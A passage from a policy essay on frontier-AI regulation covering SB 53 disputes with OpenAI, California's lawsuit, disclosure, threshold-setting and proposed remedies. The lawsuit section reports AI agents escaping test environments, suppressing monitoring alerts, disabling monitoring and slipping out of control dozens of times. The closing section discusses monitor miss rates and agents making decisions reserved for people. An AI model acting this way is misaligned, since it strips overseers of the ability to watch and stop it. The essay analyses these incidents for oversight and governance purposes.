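The first public test of the duty to follow a framework came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated its cyber capability High. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against unauthorised actions by a High model before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had broken the framework, and therefore the law.

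OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without human direction. It had no definitive test for that ability, but its indirect tests and its experts' judgment indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it.

| Reading of the framework | What triggers the safeguards | Did GPT-5.3-Codex need them? |
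|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | High cyber capability | Yes |
| OpenAI | High cyber capability and long-range autonomy | No, if OpenAI's indirect tests were right |

The dispute was therefore about a condition that critics couldn't find in the rule. OpenAI's reading makes some sense as a safety policy, because a model that loses track of its task after ten minutes is less likely to carry out an attack of its own. But if OpenAI had considered autonomy essential, it could have written that requirement into the framework before the release and published its reason, as SB 53 requires for material changes. Readers could then have objected that the company had no good test for autonomy.

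A court would have to decide who should benefit from unclear wording. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project, but they are also often reluctant to punish someone under a law for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI. Either principle could apply because under SB 53 the company writes the rule and also faces the penalty. The state has announced no penalty over the release.

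In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three further breaches (Forlini and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy the law. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and Astra without publishing the tiers for any of them.

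OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as explaining how its practices met legal requirements. It had also published extensive tests of these models, including Astra's Critical rating for hacking. But the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, so it doesn't contain the missing tier under another name.

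This allegation depends less on interpretation than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can look for a tier in a system card. Publication also worked best here, because OpenAI had made a specific promise that a small nonprofit could check without access to the company. If a court treated each missing tier as a separate violation, three releases and four dangers would make 12 violations and a maximum fine of $12 million. If it treated each release as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million.

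The case also gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises, which give critics more to check than vague ones. OpenAI would have been safer if it had promised only to "consider" the four dangers. Companies can satisfy the duty to publish with either kind of promise. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

### California's suit against OpenAI

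On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, both much older than SB 53, but not SB 53 itself. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices and so lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. That law also forbids unfair and fraudulent practices, even if they don't break any other law.

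OpenAI's public promises are important evidence for the claim that it misled people. The complaint contrasts the company's assurances about robust monitoring and secure test environments with the agents' escape, and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. A company's published commitments can therefore have legal force even when the law that required a framework doesn't cover the incident. The state has to show that the statements were likely to mislead people, which is a different question from whether the precautions were adequate.

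Bonta also uses what OpenAI disclosed after the attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's finding that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Florida had similarly quoted OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

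OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Companies may define an incident differently in different documents, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI hid 53 comparable events. Most of the incidents probably also fell outside SB 53's reporting duty, unless somebody was hurt. The state learned the larger number only after opening an investigation, and it served a subpoena on 30 September. Bonta says that OpenAI still refuses to describe all the incidents in detail and has answered largely with public information and redacted documents.

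Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can seek $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53, but judges have discretion over what counts as a violation. If a judge counted every misleading message to every customer, the total could be far larger than anything SB 53 allows. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it is seeking binding orders that would change how the company tests its models.

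The nuisance claim could matter most for safety, because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised. A judge would ask whether the company's testing substantially and unreasonably interfered with rights the public shares. California courts judge reasonableness partly by weighing the harm against the activity's social value. OpenAI could argue that it has to test dangerous abilities to build safe models, and Bonta could answer that it didn't have to test them in an environment the agents could escape. The judge would then have to decide in open court how much risk a company may impose on others while testing a model, a limit that SB 53 lets companies set in their own frameworks.

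## Is disclosure enough? The arguments and the proposed remedies

California has asked a court to judge how much risk OpenAI may impose on others while it tests a model. Most existing rules on frontier AI leave that judgment to the companies and require them only to publish their plans and sometimes to follow them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. So legislators chose disclosure partly because they could pass it. Whether disclosure protects anyone depends on what people can do with the information.

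### The case for publishing

Publication lets people with no special access compare what a company promised with what it did. Using only OpenAI's public documents, the Midas Project noticed that the company hadn't published its promised risk tiers. California's attorney general could use OpenAI's published assurances about monitoring in court, and investors can sue Anthropic if its prospectus misleads them.

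Having to publish may also improve the decision. A team that must explain in writing why a classifier's cut-off is 70 may find that nobody remembers, or that the engineer who picked it did so while working on a different product. The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides some evidence of this effect. Academic researchers began it in October 2023 by scoring 10 companies against 100 indicators of openness. For the second edition, in May 2024, they asked companies to report on themselves, and 14 did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies developed internal transparency processes for the 2024 edition and disclosed new information.

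The Index's average score then fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, which may explain part of the fall. Still, companies could choose what to disclose, and in 2025 they disclosed on average less than half of what the researchers looked for.

The total also doesn't reflect how much each item matters. Training compute was one of the subjects companies were most secretive about, and it determines whether SB 53 covers a model. A company could withhold that figure, lose a point or two, and still rank near the top.

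### Information without power

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018) that people too easily mistake the ability to look inside a system for the ability to control it. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay on software that governments buy from private companies, quotes their view that "transparency alone cannot create accountable systems". As an example of the power outsiders lack, it cites the aftermath of the space shuttle Columbia's breakup in 2003. NASA received dozens of requests under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act doesn't cover private companies, so nobody could use it to get records from the shuttle's main contractor. Outsiders are in a similar position with AI companies, since they can read what the companies publish but have no general right to request the rest.

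This objection applies to some settings much more than others. A reader who thought Anthropic's uplift limit of 2.8 was too high had nobody to appeal to. But when a small nonprofit noticed that OpenAI had left out its risk tiers, a state official could seek a fine, which gave publication some force.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied American disclosure laws in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They concluded that published information changes what people do when they can use it in choices they already make, and when the organisation that disclosed it notices those choices and responds. Restaurants in Los Angeles County, for example, have to post a hygiene grade in the window. A diner who sees a C can eat elsewhere, and losing customers gives the owner a reason to clean the kitchen.

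A 244-page system card is much harder to use than a hygiene grade in a restaurant window. Outside organisations can summarise such information, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) does by grading companies on safety. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, partly for its relatively strong transparency, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. But diners avoid a dirty kitchen to protect their own health, whereas a programmer who chooses a model for its code bears almost none of the risk that it will help someone start a pandemic, so even a clear grade gives them little reason to switch.

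Large customers could have more influence. The Knight Institute essay proposes that governments consider openness alongside price when they buy AI systems, and make some contracts conditional on sharing data. A company that refused to state its thresholds could then lose a contract. This would affect only companies that want government business, but it wouldn't require a new regulator.

Companies have their own reasons to object to disclosure. Details of a safeguard can help attackers, though a company can usually state its limit without revealing its tests. Disclosure can also help competitors. Businesses make most Freedom of Information Act requests, according to the Knight Institute essay, and some use them to gather intelligence on other firms. A company that is the only one to publish the level of risk it accepts also exposes itself to criticism that its rivals avoid. A rule requiring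 every company to publish the same items would remove most of that disadvantage.

Gaming is harder to prevent, because a developer can stop training just below 10^26 operations or tune a model to a known test. A limit stated in expected deaths is harder to game in this way, but the developer can stay within it by underestimating the risk, so someone outside the company has to check the estimate.

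### Who should choose the thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society who should set thresholds. The survey ran in autumn 2024, and 166 people rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
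| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |

Under SB 53, companies choose their own thresholds, the arrangement the experts liked least. They also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the choice (1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

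Private-sector respondents, about a fifth of those who gave their sector, were neutral on whether companies should derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), while the rest tended to agree that they should (0.70). Koessler and colleagues recommend this approach, which would force a company to decide how much harm it accepts.

More than half of the 379 people invited to the survey didn't take part, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are a good idea. The survey also measures what experts think, not how much risk the public would tolerate. A public consultation that ran alongside it attracted 45 people, and none of its six questions was about how much harm they would accept.

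The experts were less keen on input from the general public (0.66) than from academics (1.43), and some warned that most people lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. There is a reasonable case for expert judgment, since tests of dangerous abilities often conflict, as they did for Claude Opus 4, and weighing them takes training. The experts were evenly balanced on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. But the case for expert judgment applies to how dangerous a model is, and gives experts no special authority over how much danger other people should accept.

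Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, think AI companies and safety organisations have taken over both estimating risk and deciding how much to tolerate. They compare AI with nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with the estimate, and society's decision-makers choose what to tolerate. He recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of 1 death a year per 10,000 people, about the level of risk people accept in ordinary life. In a country of 340 million, that would allow 34,000 deaths a year.

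Starr also argued that adding up harm isn't a neutral way to measure it. The total is the same whether one person is disabled for 365 days or 365 people are disabled for a day each, but many people would consider the first much worse. A company that compares risks only by expected deaths has taken a position on questions like this.

According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI developers have replaced the old approach with looser versions of terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", and have used a supposed arms race with China to justify accepting more risk. Their history is slightly oversimplified, since Starr was an engineer and recommended a limit himself. They also write mainly about military systems, which have established safety standards. A general-purpose model has so many uses that engineers would struggle to list the ways it could fail. But Starr's division of labour still helps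 in reading a safety framework. Experts were the right people to estimate Anthropic's figure of 2.53 for Opus 4, but they had no better claim than anyone else to set the 2.8, which was a decision about what to accept.

Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz would probably find even this division too simple. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they argue that a word like "safe" stays vague until somebody decides what it means for a particular system, and that developers make many such decisions before anyone estimates the risk. They want affected people to help make those decisions and to be able to object later. The census example supports their view, because tribal nations knew which population totals mattered before the Bureau had settled how to measure accuracy. Their advice is harder to apply to a pandemic, which could affect everyone, so "affected people"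 would have to mean elected representatives or a random sample of the public.

In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concludes in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. The first of the ten gaps it finds in British policy is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. But the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to contribute to industry-wide standards and is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so Parliament could regulate what they offer in Britain much more easily than how they train their models.

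### Six remedies compared

Each of the main proposals would add something to publication, but they differ in who could question a decision and what could happen next.

| Remedy | Who could question a decision | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed outside evaluators | The evaluator, then federal and state officials | A fine for each day of a violation |
| Government hazard levels | Federal examiners inside the company | Liability for some military uses, but no stated power to stop a release |
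| Amodei's November plan | Outside testers and the government | The government blocks a training run |
| Liability | Injured people, prosecutors and courts | Damages or criminal penalties |
| Public deliberation | Members of the public | None, unless officials or companies have to respond |
| Reporting on automated AI research | The government and independent assessors | None directly, but officials could use the reports to justify an emergency order |

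### Evaluators with a right of access

METR could question Anthropic about its research but couldn't compel an answer or publish everything it learned. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would strengthen evaluators' position. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), each of the largest developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation that is licensed by a federal official and has access to unredacted material. The organisation would continually assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

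The bill would cover some companies that escape the heavier duties in SB 53. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, says a developer would count as "large" with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A well-funded laboratory with modest sales would therefore need a yearly independent audit. The commentary calls the proposal "a visibility bill at heart", but one with strong enforcement.

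The penalties include a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a company gained $50 million by releasing a model a week early, it would have to remain in violation for 50 days before the maximum fine for one violation cancelled the gain. A daily fine is a much stronger deterrent than a single payment of $1 million, though a rich company might still find a short violation worthwhile.

Each developer would also hire its own evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason to please its client, though the risk of losing its licence would give it a reason not to. If the developer defines "acceptable", it could still earn a good report by meeting a weak standard, as it could under the White House accord. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that officials can limit how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify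 and audit. Auditors would then check developers against limits set by officials.

### Hazard levels set by the government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, would transfer the choice of thresholds from companies to federal agencies. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months. The proposal models the levels on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic also drew on biosafety levels when it designed its AI Safety Levels, but it chose the levels itself.

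The proposal would place federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, to review safeguards while the companies build each model. An examiner at OpenAI in August could have checked when the company wrote its standard for Critical models. But the proposal doesn't specify what happens if a company rejects an examiner's findings. Its penalties apply to defence contractors that conceal serious risks, recklessly ignore warnings or misrepresent their systems. The proposal also gives the public no part in choosing the levels.

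In September, senators were discussing a stronger proposal, which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Companies could then stop publishing the documents they now publish under state law, unless Congress required something similar.

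A coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to avoid that exchange. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the top three developers have all retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. The changes at Anthropic and OpenAI partly fit this description, although some of OpenAI's changes added protections.

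Giving the choice to the government doesn't guarantee that the public will see it. The Trump administration's framework, for example, is still secret. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right have asked for its release, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

Any common scale would also require a way to compare the companies' existing thresholds, which use different words, baselines and tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a method for this, which it describes as a tool for comparison, audit and coordination, but it does not provide a complete set of validated values. Six months may therefore be too short to set good hazard levels, though the agencies could publish rough ones and revise them.

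### Amodei's plan

In his November essay, Dario Amodei proposed laws that would require frontier companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The power to block training matters most, because it would let the government act before a dangerous model exists. Anthropic now decides for itself whether it is "satisfied" enough to begin pretraining, but under the plan an official could disagree and stop it. The public would still need to know what makes a run too risky, or the official's private judgment would just replace the company's.

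A mandatory wait also keeps companies from losing ground to rivals under the same law, which a voluntary wait can't do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI capabilities are doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a company that waited 90 days while its rivals continued could fall behind by as much as three-quarters of a doubling. Foreign developers could still gain ground during a mandatory wait.

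David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. But if Anthropic's only aim were to protect its business, it would be odd for it to want the government to have the power to stop its training. Legislators could test the objection by checking who sets the length of the wait and who defines a "much stronger" model.

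### Liability

Courts can make a company hand over documents it would not otherwise publish. If a classifier failed and someone was hurt, a plaintiff's lawyer could ask for the classifier's cut-off, the alternatives engineers considered and the emails in which they chose between them. The settings would be evidence of whether the company had been careful, and a judge could order it to pay damages.

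Several American proposals would make such cases easier. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House draft to help people harmed by AI sue developers for damages.

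Liability works best for harms that are common enough to reach court and small enough for a company to pay for. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the developer's expected bill is only $500 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Requiring insurance could narrow the gap, but probably no insurer would cover the full amount. Courts also act after the harm, which is too late to prevent a pandemic.

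### Public deliberation

Public deliberation could establish how much risk people are willing to bear for a model's benefits, a question that evaluators and courts tend to treat as settled. Members of a randomly chosen panel wouldn't need to understand virology, because experts could give them a few options, such as 20 extra expected deaths a year with quick access to a useful research tool, or 2 with a delay of six months. The experts could ask which options the members would accept and why, and whether their answer would change if the deaths might all occur in one disaster.

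The panel would need good estimates, and whoever chose its options would strongly influence the result. The Census Bureau's consultation had the second weakness, because people could argue about how much noise to add but not about whether to add any. A panel on AI should therefore be able to reject every option it is offered.

Without a duty to respond, a company or ministry could acknowledge the panel's work and change nothing. A modest duty would require it to publish a threshold within the panel's range or explain to a legislature why it had not. The legislature could then question the explanation and, if the explanation was poor, change the law.

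### Reports on AI that does the research

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, the Apollo Research report, proposes a reporting standard for what it calls "Handoff", the delegation of AI research to AI agents. A new federal task force would write the standard. Companies would report confidentially to the government, publicly in their safety documents, or both, and independent assessors would check the reports.

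Some of the proposed measures would reveal weaknesses that current disclosures leave out. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Under one proposal, a company would plant flaws, such as a hidden backdoor in code, and count how many escaped both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. If 80 of 1,000 planted flaws got through, the company would report a miss rate of 8 percent. American airport security already uses a similar test, in which software adds fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays.

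Another measure would be the time from an agent's action to an effective human response. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. A company that reported only its alert times would have counted this as a success. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that a surge of flags could overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 reviews a week, a backlog of 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, though staff could presumably work faster in an emergency.

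These figures would give officials much better evidence, but someone would still have to decide whether a miss rate of 8 percent is tolerable. The proposal also includes no penalty for a bad result, so its force would depend on other laws, such as the FRONTIER Act with its emergency powers.

Companies would also list the decisions they reserve for people, such as starting a large training run or deploying a model internally, and report any case in which an AI agent made one anyway. To check that people were exercising real judgment, companies would plant flawed proposals and record how many the responsible staff rejected. An executive who approved nearly all of them would still be legally in charge, but a board or a regulator would have good reason to question whether the executive was exercising real judgment.
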